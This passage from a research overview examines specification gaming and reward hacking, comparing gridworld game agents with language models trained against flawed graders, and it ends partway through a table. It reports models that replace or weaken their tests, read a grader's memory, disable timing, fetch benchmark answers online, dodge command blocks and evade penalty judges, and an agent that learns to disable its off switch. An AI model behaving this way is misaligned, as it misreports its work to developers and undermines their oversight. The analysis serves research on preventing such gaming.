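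The ordinary learner started with the same pretrained weights and stored experience as the full method and still hacked, so pretraining alone wasn't enough. The test didn't work without pretraining either, because an untrained evaluator has no basis for preferring the intended behaviour. But the test needed very little pretraining to work. In Box Moving, some runs avoided hacking after 100 pretraining steps and all did after 300, although most hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

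The results with the frozen reward model show that pretraining supplied most of what the agents needed, provided that later training kept using it. The test's contribution is clearest in a task called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor is always present during pretraining but only half the time afterwards, and crossing the cell reduces the reward only when the supervisor is there. With the frozen reward model and no test, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. The frozen model also did badly in Tomato Watering, but there the full method had an extra advantage, a model of the world that misleading observations didn't affect.

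These results depend on the designers already knowing the exploit, because they had to identify and remove it to build a safe version of a grid task. Opryshko and colleagues say that their method wouldn't stop an agent like the CoastRunners boat if its reward model had already learned to reward the boosts the boat collects. The agent's learned estimates can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The test became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, a purely visual change.

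### Staying close to human play

Training can use human play as a starting point or as a lasting constraint, and the board game Diplomacy illustrates the difference. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, giving orders to their units simultaneously. Winning nearly always requires cooperation. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

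*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely by playing against itself. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it learned a style that "differs radically" from that of agents trained on human games. A single DORA agent did no better than average against six human-trained agents, while a single human-trained agent lost badly against six DORA agents.

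In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human Diplomacy players. Their agent, Diplodocus, then learned by self-play, with a KL penalty in its planning algorithm for departing from the imitation network. They varied the size of the penalty to represent different types of player. Imitating people's moves is the closest any of these game agents comes to simulating someone, but the network predicts only orders to units on a map, not a character's traits or beliefs.

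Bakhtin and colleagues measured how human-like each policy remained by checking how often its most likely move matched the human's in about 630 games held out of the imitation training. One version, Diplodocus-High, became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. DORA moved away from human play as training went on, and so did DNVI, which started from an imitation network but trained without the penalty. In games among a varied set of mostly human-like agents, Diplodocus-High averaged 28% of the points, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%, where an even share would be about 14%.

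Diplodocus-High also did well in a tournament with 62 human players, with an average score of 27% over 50 games compared with DORA's 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best humans. One expert, who didn't know which agent was which, called DORA's opening play as Russia "bonkers".

The experiment measures how conventional an agent's play is, not whether the agent games its reward. The reward came from the game's own scoring system, and DORA's strange moves didn't exploit a flaw in it. They relied on conventions that its human opponents didn't share. The experiment does show that a penalty can change which strategies an agent learns. As with language models, though, such a penalty would do little against an exploit that is already common in the play it keeps the agent close to.

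### When no penalty is the right size

Staying close to a safe policy can also prevent an agent from improving. Suppose a safe policy earns 5 points. The intended solution earns 10 but lies at a distance of 4 from the safe policy, and an exploit earns 30 at a distance of 6. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the intended solution beats the safe policy only if

$$10 - 4\lambda > 5, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < 1.25.$$

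But it beats the exploit only if

$$10 - 4\lambda > 30 - 6\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > 10.$$

No penalty satisfies both conditions, because the exploit still scores highest under a small penalty, and a penalty large enough to rule it out also keeps the agent at the safe policy.

Opryshko and colleagues looked for this problem in their four grid tasks, using penalties like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in *Correlated Proxies*. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty worked in any of the ten runs, however they measured distance or constructed the policies. In Absent Supervisor, at least one penalty worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on those choices. They compared policies they had already trained instead of training new ones under the penalty, so these figures show whether the penalised objective ranks the policies correctly, but not which policy would result from training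 on it.

The effect of a prior on gaming depends on what happens to the prior during later training. It can keep an agent near the intended behaviour if a penalty, a frozen reward model or a test continues to hold the agent there, though this sometimes limits legitimate improvement. Without such a constraint, reinforcement learning can override the prior, and the skills or starting points it provides can help the agent find exploits that random play would almost never find. Gaming does not require a blank start, since the ordinary learners that Opryshko and colleagues trained had already practised without the exploit and still learned to use it.

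## Language models in the test environments built for game agents

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of system by putting a language model into an environment built for agents trained from scratch, so that the reward and the exploit stay the same and only the agent changes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a suite of such environments designed at DeepMind. Nearly nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* adapted the suite for language models.

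### Two scores for every episode

A gridworld is a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Each of the nine environments in the suite has two scores. The agent trains on the observed reward, which serves as the proxy. The hidden performance score measures what the designers want, and the agent never receives it. In four environments the two scores are identical and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a test board that differs from the training board. In the other five, an agent can do well on one score and badly on the other.

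Boat Race is a simplified version of CoastRunners. Its track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and the middle square of each side has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point on every step and gets 3 points whenever it moves onto an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The hidden score adds 1 for each step clockwise. In the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, it also subtracts 1 for any other step, including a bump into a wall. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can also earn points by stepping onto an arrow, stepping back and stepping on again.

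In Absent Supervisor, the goal is worth 50 points and each step again costs 1. The direct route takes three steps but crosses a penalty square, while the way round takes nine. Crossing the square always takes 30 points off the hidden score. It takes 30 points off the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The rules give these averages:

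| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Always takes the short cut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the short cut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

The policy with the highest observed reward therefore behaves well only under supervision.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on each environment: A2C, which uses policy gradients, and Rainbow, which learns to estimate the value of actions. Both had small networks that started from random weights. Each trained for a million steps in 20 runs, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter. In Absent Supervisor, both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. In Boat Race, both moved back and forth instead of completing laps. Neither result surprised the researchers, who point out that the algorithms have no mechanism for pursuing a score they can't observe.

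### Boat Race pays the same for both policies

A boat that goes clockwise earns 2 points for stepping onto an arrow (3 for the arrow, less 1 for the step), then loses 1 point for stepping onto the corner beyond it. A boat that steps onto the same arrow again and again also earns 2 points for each step on and loses 1 for each step back. Both receive

$$+2,\ -1,\ +2,\ -1,\ \dots$$

for as long as the episode lasts. The returns are equal at any discount factor, because the rewards match step by step.

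No policy can get an observed reward above 25 in 50 steps. No two arrow squares are next to each other, so the agent can enter one at most every second step, or 25 times in total, which gives 3 × 25 − 50 = 25. Lapping and stepping back and forth both reach this maximum, but lapping gets a hidden score of 50 and stepping back and forth gets 0.

DeepMind's designers knew about the tie and noted in a code comment that "other solutions get the same reward" as going clockwise. Boat Race is a poor copy of CoastRunners in this respect, because its exploit earns only as much as the intended behaviour. In CoastRunners, the boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the course.

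A2C and Rainbow most likely settled on moving back and forth because it is easier to learn than completing laps. The reward cannot explain the choice. Once an agent has learned that moving right from the starting corner earns points, stepping back from the arrow returns it to a corner where it already knows what to do. If it carries on instead, it reaches a corner where the move that earns points is down, which it has to learn separately. A player moving at random steps on and off the first arrow in its first two moves once in 16 episodes, but completes a lap in its first eight moves only once in about 65,000.

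These agents could not tell which way an arrow pointed, because DeepMind's code turns the board into numbers before the agent receives it, and all four arrows become the same number, 3. They could still tell an arrow square from a blank one.

### Language models with no stated goal

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* shows the boards as text, in which the arrows keep their shapes. The researchers first tested four language models without further training, in 100 episodes per environment across five random seeds. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps, half the original length. The prompts printed in the paper describe the model's symbol, its possible moves, the board, and what it saw and did in the last few steps. They don't mention a goal or a reward.

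The table gives the Boat Race results, along with benchmarks calculated from the rules. The last column shows the average number of times the model moved onto an arrow in the right direction, calculated from the observed reward.

| Player | Observed reward | Hidden score | Correct arrow entries, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves (calculated) | −31 | −25 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 10 |
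| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 25 |
| Perfect back-and-forth (calculated) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed about six laps per episode, close to the maximum, and earned the highest observed reward of the four. Because its prompt contained no goal, it must have inferred what to do from the board, where arrows arranged in a ring suggest a circuit. An agent trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of what arrows mean. The model may also have seen the puzzle before, since the suite has been public since 2017. The researchers left descriptions of the environments out of the prompts partly to reduce this risk.

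GPT-5-mini's scores suggest that it made some progress around the track, although the researchers present it as the contrasting case, an agent that locks into stepping on and off one arrow and never advances. Its hidden score of 12.66 requires an average of at least a lap and a half of net clockwise movement, and in the episode they illustrate, the loop began only after step 36. GPT-5-mini also earned less than half of the available observed reward. At a higher reasoning effort, its hidden score rose to 21.2, still far below that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

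Qwen3-235B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini had the two weakest results, which are hard to call gaming because the models scored badly on both measures. They resemble the greenhouse robot that bumps into a wall more than the one that waters its sensors.

The same problem arises in Absent Supervisor. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39, both slightly below what always taking the short cut would earn. The researchers confirm that all four models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have gone the long way under supervision, where the short cut earns 24 fewer points of observed reward. These models headed for the goal, and their prompts didn't mention that one square carried a penalty.

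A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In the suite's off-switch task, the direct route to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a short detour to press a button. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so the hidden score counts only episodes in which the agent wasn't frozen. With 50-step episodes, the average observed reward is about −4 for the direct route and 38 for the detour. This strongly favours disabling the switch, and A2C learned to press the button.

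Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27 and an observed score of −1.64, about what the direct route gives. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the freezing square for an item to collect and, when the square froze it, concluded that it had picked the item up. A model that understood the off switch and accepted interruption, despite the large amount of lost reward, would have earned the same score.

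### Telling the model more about the task

To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the task, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, or nearly three laps, and its observed reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82. Since both rose, the instruction seems mainly to have cleared up confusion about the task. The researchers instead describe the change as a move from "a clear exploit" to genuine progress, but an exploit would have earned a high observed reward without the instruction, and stating the goal would then have lowered that reward.

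The model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no stated goal. The researchers conclude that the prompt isn't the main cause of the gap. That seems right for this pair, although they ran the test on only one model, in one environment.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a fuller description of the same boards, including coordinates and how the moves work. The models planned a whole sequence of moves at once. In Boat Race, both completed clean laps by default, scoring 10 observed points and 20 hidden points, which matches 20 steps of lapping. In Absent Supervisor, both took the short cut every time under a fixed prompt, supervised or not.

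Gallego then let the models revise their own instructions over three rounds of three episodes. When a model saw only its observed reward between rounds, its play in Boat Race often got worse. Claude's median observed reward fell to −5 and its median hidden reward to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the model lost observed reward too, so it failed at both the proxy and the intended task.

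The results were better when the models also received a one-bit warning after each unsafe step, with no explanation of what was wrong. With the warning, Gemini took the long way in every final episode of Absent Supervisor, for a hidden score of 41, and Claude's median rose from 17 to 25. Gallego ran only three seeds per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A2C or Rainbow could use such a warning only if the designers built it into the reward, and would then need many more episodes to learn from it. A language model can turn a few warnings into a written rule and follow it without any change to its weights. This ability helps only if someone supplies information about the designer's intent. These warnings came from the hidden score, which designers of real tasks usually don't have.

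### Training on the observed reward

The training experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* come closer to the original setup. The researchers used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward. Before training, they tested whether each model already gamed the tasks.

The untrained models did badly on both scores. In Boat Race, their average observed scores were between −24 and −36 and their average hidden scores between −23 and −29, roughly what random moves would produce. In Absent Supervisor, their hidden scores were −50 or worse, so they almost never reached the goal, and their observed scores were at most 6 points higher. The researchers conclude that training created the later gap between the two scores, which is probably true, though a model that can't reach the goal has little opportunity to show such a gap.

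After training in Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models earned an observed reward of about 22, with a hidden score near 0. All four sizes stepped back and forth on a single arrow. The maximum observed reward in a 50-step episode is 25, and a score of 22 means entering an arrow correctly 24 times out of a possible 25, so these two models had almost solved the task as the reward defined it. The researchers' table for the four models they tested without training lists a maximum of about 50, which applies to the original 100-step episodes.

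In Absent Supervisor, two of the three 7B runs reached about +25 observed and +10 hidden, while the third stalled. The 14B model reached about +40 and +25. The gap between observed and hidden scores is 15 points at both sizes. Under the environment's rules, any model that always takes the short cut when unsupervised would show exactly this gap, because it avoids a 30-point penalty in half of its episodes.

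These behaviours fit Krakovna's definition of specification gaming. They don't fit the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* if the untrained model is the baseline, because training raised the hidden scores. In Boat Race, the scores rose from between −23 and −29 to about 0, largely because the models stopped wasting moves. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model gained more than 80 points. Training on the proxy made these models better at the intended task but left them well short of what the designers wanted.

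### Was the problem a lack of exploration?

The researchers' explanation is that competent models settle on an exploit before they sample the safe policy. If they are right, these models differ in an important way from agents trained from scratch, which explore badly because they start out knowing nothing.

The rewards in Boat Race undermine this explanation. If one boat in a group of four rollouts laps perfectly and the other three step back and forth perfectly, all four returns are 25, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the difference. Larger groups would have been more likely to include a completed lap, but GRPO would not have favoured it over perfect back-and-forth movement. The researchers also blame the loss of information about individual steps, but that can't be the cause either, because the two policies earn identical rewards at every step.

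Exploration can still influence which of two equally rewarded policies an agent learns. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this in language models graded by another language model with several loopholes. The first loophole that a GRPO-trained model exploited depended on how often the model already produced the relevant pattern and how often the grader accepted it. Together, these two rates identified that loophole in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the grader's error rate alone did so in only 6. In Boat Race, lapping and stepping back and forth earn equal reward, so the agent should learn whichever behaviour is more common at the start.

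A lack of competence also seems unlikely to have held the models back. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models played Boat Race at about chance level. A2C and Rainbow started with no competence and developed the same habit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model that read the board best, was the one that completed laps.

In Absent Supervisor, the safe policy earns slightly less observed reward than the exploit, 41 against 44, so the model might not have kept to it even after finding it. The 14B model seems to have found the long way round. A policy that always takes the shortcut averages an observed reward of only 32, so a model that averages about 40 must often go the long way when the supervisor is present. The researchers say that the models never discovered the safe path, which fits the smaller models' scores but not the 14B model's. They also stopped the 14B run before it had converged.

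This helps to explain why their remedies failed:

- **Finer credit assignment.** They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a method that also compares actions taken from the same position. It made no difference in Absent Supervisor, where the short cut really is the better action for an unsupervised agent. They don't report results for it in Boat Race.
- **Prompts that encourage exploration.** In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first and then returned to the short cut once it had found how much that route earned.
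- **A longer history.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help either. The extra steps contain no evidence that the short cut is unwanted.
- **An entropy bonus.** Even a bonus that produced more varied routes would have left the reward for each route unchanged.

All four change how the model searches or learns, and none changes which policy scores highest.

Exploration does matter when the reward favours the intended behaviour. Island Navigation, another environment in the suite, has a correct reward: reaching the goal earns about 45 points overall, while falling into the water ends the episode with a small loss. The models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to walk straight into the water. They had mistaken it for the goal, and ending the episode quickly lost them fewer points than wandering around. This was a failure of exploration, because they missed a policy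 that would have earned them far more reward. One run of the 14B model found the goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs at that size did not.

The cleaning gridworld that Osei built for an agent trained from scratch shows both effects. Its proxy reward barely distinguished covering dirt from delivering it, but random exploration finds covering far more easily because it takes a single action, while delivering takes a long chain. Osei's remedy combined a penalty on covering with demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an early version, new experience gradually overwrote the stored demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards its earlier level. Changing the reward was enough only once the agent also had a steady supply of examples of the better policy.

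The study did not test a similar change to Boat Race, which would have tested the exploration explanation directly. If stepping back off an arrow carried an extra 3-point penalty, perfect laps would still score 25 points in 50 steps, but stepping back and forth would score −50. If models still failed to learn laps under that reward, poor exploration would be the likely cause.

All four Qwen2.5 models in the Boat Race experiment were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had already trained them to answer as an assistant. The researchers chose them because small models with only pretraining often produced invalid moves. The Qwen2.5 models developed the same habit as A2C and Rainbow, which had no persona, so a bad character isn't needed to explain it. But no pretrained model without the Assistant persona was trained on the same board for comparison, so we can't tell whether the persona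 made the habit more or less likely.

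## Language models trained and tested against flawed graders

In Boat Race, a language model has four moves and one obvious exploit. Developers more often use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. In programming problems, the model's code runs alongside the program that grades it, so the model may be able to exploit a fault in the grading program.

### Models that could rewrite their own tests

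In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, so that earlier training of that kind couldn't explain the results. Both models were instruction-tuned, like those in the Boat Race experiment.

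Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. In one version of the environment, the model could also replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this. As in Boat Race, the exploit earned exactly as much as the intended behaviour.

Both models went through the same stages in all five repetitions:

- For about ten training steps, many attempts replaced the test function, but the replacements contained real checks that the model's own code failed.
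- Until about step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that they went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that printed a message and checked nothing. These attempts soon dominated training.

Wu and Tang count the early replacements as failed hacking, but these replacements could equally have been innocent. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a test that rejects the model's own program does not help it cheat. If the models picked up the habit of writing tests from their training text, part of the exploit came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only had to remove the checks.

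By the end of training, Phi-4-mini replaced the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, the two models solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. Wu and Tang also trained copies without access to the tests. Those copies solved 15.2% and 6.8%, and when they could later replace the tests, they did so 2.5% and 1.9% of the time. The copies had the same starting weights, problems and algorithm, so reinforcement learning on programming made these models exploit their tests only when doing so had earned reward.

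The models returned to the exploit because they solved too few problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to replacing the tests, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. Wu and Tang also capped how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made both models return to the exploit sooner.

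GRPO would produce this pattern because it reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. Each problem gets sixteen attempts. If all sixteen programs compile, but one passes by replacing the tests and the other fifteen fail, the exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If eight of the other fifteen are correct solutions, the exploit's advantage drops to about 0.9, the same as that of each correct solution.

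Wu and Tang also looked for signs of deceit in the models' internal activity. They recorded how each model represented pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as deceiving an evaluator or taking an illegitimate shortcut, and then measured how strongly each idea appeared while the model wrote code. The shortcut measure separated exploits from other attempts very well, while the deception measure did so much less well. They interpret this as opportunism more than deliberate scheming. However, their published examples of shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, so it is unsurprising that the shortcut measure closely matches gaming.

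### When an exploit takes over

Deng and colleagues studied the timing of hacking in 325 training runs on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used LeetCode problems and the same reward amounts as Wu and Tang, and left one of two loopholes open in each run:

- In the overwrite version, the prompt named the function that would test the solution but didn't show it, so the model could write its own.
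- In the lazy version, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code that passed them. Code that handled only those examples earned full reward.

A model that returned stored answers in the lazy version was arguably following its instructions, so the overwrite version is the better test of gaming.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which a model hacks in at least half of its sampled attempts. A model that hacked more often at the start of training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that rarely did.

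Part of the reason may be how hacks were counted. In the overwrite version, an attempt counted as a hack if its test function was strictly weaker than the hidden tests, which typically contain dozens of cases. A test function with three honest checks could meet that definition, so the starting rate may include harmless test-writing as well as attempts that would develop into an exploit.

The order of the problems also affected when hacking took over. Developers often start with easy problems and move on to hard ones, but hacking took over earlier with this order than with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems then pile up late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. This fits what Wu and Tang found. Four orderings designed to delay hacking pushed back its onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones, and the models also solved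 slightly more problems honestly before that point. Better ordering only delayed hacking, since the loophole stayed open throughout.

To choose these orderings, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often the model solves, hacks or fails each problem. If $S_t$ holds those shares at step $t$ and $B_t$ is the batch of attempts at that step, the update has the form

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

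The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, so a hack that earns reward on one problem can make the model hack more often on others.

This spread between problems helps explain why storing the visible expected outputs came to dominate in the lazy version. At the start, programs that did this were much rarer than wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, which were fairly common. But storing the outputs works on every problem, while a wrong algorithm that passes by luck works on only one.

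Chance also had a large effect on the onset. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the typical onset in the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Forecasting from five real runs of the same training recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because runs that differed only in their random seed varied so much. Both forecasts had zero error for the one recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. In such cases, Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as the onset. A model that is capable of using a known loophole and is rewarded for doing so may therefore still not develop the habit within a given amount of training.

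### Before and after reasoning training

Commercial models learn from many graders that outsiders never see, so researchers usually have to compare finished models. Early demonstrations covered little ground. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), for instance, showed reasoning models gaming a toy chess environment in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wanted a broader test and built eight settings, three of which involve coding. Among them:

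- A sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging a sale that doesn't count.
- An email assistant decides which messages the user should read, and one of them recommends replacing the assistant.
- A data-entry agent must summarise an article from an empty file, while the checking code looks only at the format of the answer.
- A programmer must pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output.

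The four pairs of models compared were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3-32B. The reinforcement learning that separated the earlier and later models included mathematics and coding problems. Gaming rose least, by 32%, in the OLMo models, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of R1 and QwQ. In every other pair, it rose by at least 56%.

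Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301% in those with coding. A 301% rise brings the rate to about four times its original level, for example from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%. The larger rise in coding settings could have occurred because the models learned exploits from coding graders, or because reinforcement learning mainly made them better at coding.

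Greater capability explains some of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data entry task to game it. To game it with an invented summary, a model still has to save the summary in the right file.

The models in each pair also differ in other ways. The later ones usually write out more reasoning before they answer, and some were also trained against learned reward models. The later OLMo model also had a round of preference training without reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that earned reward in training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

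Another of their experiments changed how much a model reasoned while keeping its weights fixed. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Longer reasoning alone can therefore raise the rate a little. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no written reasoning.

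Wu and Tang's comparison controls for capability better, since it changed only whether the exploit was available in training, but it tested the models on the same exploit they had practised. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested situations that the models probably hadn't trained on, but their controls were weaker. Together, the two studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning can cause gaming in language models, but neither can show how much of the gaming in any commercial model came from flawed graders.

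### Models that can recognise an exploit

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes exploits that no game agent could have written. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader computed the correct answer, then compared it with the program's output. o3's program searched the grader's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a function that the grader needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined equality between values so that any output matched.

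METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its approach was what the user wanted.

The CoastRunners agent could not have answered such a question. METR makes this comparison, pointing out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Ignorance could explain that agent's gaming, but it cannot explain o3's on at least some tasks.

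An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the same judgement played any role while the model was writing the exploit. METR has some evidence on this from o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector over that reasoning for 2,752 earlier requests and shared the highest-scoring examples, which contained explicit reasoning about the exploits, much like the explanations in o3's visible output. METR still allows that the model may treat an evaluation as a puzzle in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

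METR's human testers earned more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task the way the models did. But the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

The rate at which o3 gamed its tasks varied widely between task suites. METR found gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed every run. METR suggests that the difference may come from RE-Bench showing the model the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to get around and may also draw the model's attention to that option. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

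A language model that knows how graders work can find far more exploits than an agent that relies on trial and error, as the boat did to find its lagoon. The model can read the scoring code and work out what it fails to check. In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the checking code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

A language model can sometimes game a test without seeing the grader. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. It describes a case, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult research questions with internet access. In some runs, the model identified the benchmark the questions came from, then searched online for the encrypted answers. Anthropic found two runs in which this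 succeeded and sixteen in which it failed. A network trained from random weights on one game could not do this, because it has learned nothing about benchmarks.

### Instructions, penalties and repairs

If a model can tell that users don't want an exploit, asking it not to use one might be enough to prevent it. METR tested this on a task that o3 gamed most of the time, adding different sentences to the prompt and running each version 20 times. The table gives the results as Rogero reproduces them.

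| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task only in ways its designer probably meant | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of the additions clearly helped.

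Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the exploit, such as telling the programmer not to write special cases for the tests. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. Giving the model an honest alternative to gaming also helped in some cases. When the prompt told the data-entry agent to skip any task it couldn't solve, Grok's rate fell to 7% and every other model's fell below 3%.

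Forbidding an exploit through instructions is an option only with language models, since the boat could not follow instructions. Someone has to know the exploit before they can forbid it, and a designer who knows it can often repair the grader instead. Opryshko and colleagues faced the same limit when they built safe versions of their grid tasks.

Developers can also penalise gaming during training. Wu and Tang tested two penalties, which both reduced test replacement but did not eliminate it. For the first, they had Claude 4.5 Haiku judge whether each attempt exploited the grader and lowered the reward when it did. This cut the rate of test replacement from 99.9% to 31.6% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% in Llama. The second penalty, based on their measure of shortcuts in the model's internal activity, cut the rates further, to 24.9% and 15.1%, and restored much of the models' ability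 to solve problems honestly.

METR warns that such penalties also reward exploits the judge misses. It cites research at OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect. This danger exists even when a system knows nothing about anyone's intentions, as with Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved to pass his test without understanding it. But a language model can do more to evade a judge than those programs could, because it can write misleading explanations and may learn to leave incriminating steps out of its reasoning.

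METR would prefer that developers use the judge to find exploits and then fix the grader, without punishing the model. Fixing the grader removes the reward for the exploit, as it did for Sims's virtual creatures, but a capable agent may look for another way to get the reward. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that agents had been using to look up solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

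### Longer tasks and more capable models

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, more capable game-playing agents often exploited flaws in their rewards more. Results for language models conflict, partly because researchers measure different things.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The measure of gaming was

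$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that the program passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. By this measure, more capable models gamed less. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also grew with project size. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by at least 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

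Such a gap can come from deliberate cheating or from poor engineering. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which is clearly an exploit. Other agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined, a mistake an inexperienced programmer might make in good faith. Weaker models probably make more of these honest mistakes, so the result doesn't show that they cheat more.

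Rogero lists two studies that found the opposite trend, with more capable models gaming more. The exceptions were GPT models in a report by the coding company Cursor and Claude models in the ImpossibleBench benchmark. These exceptions suggest that gaming depends on how a developer trains its models as well as on how capable they are.

By mid-2026, gaming had become common enough to spoil measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half of the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the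 secret tests.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
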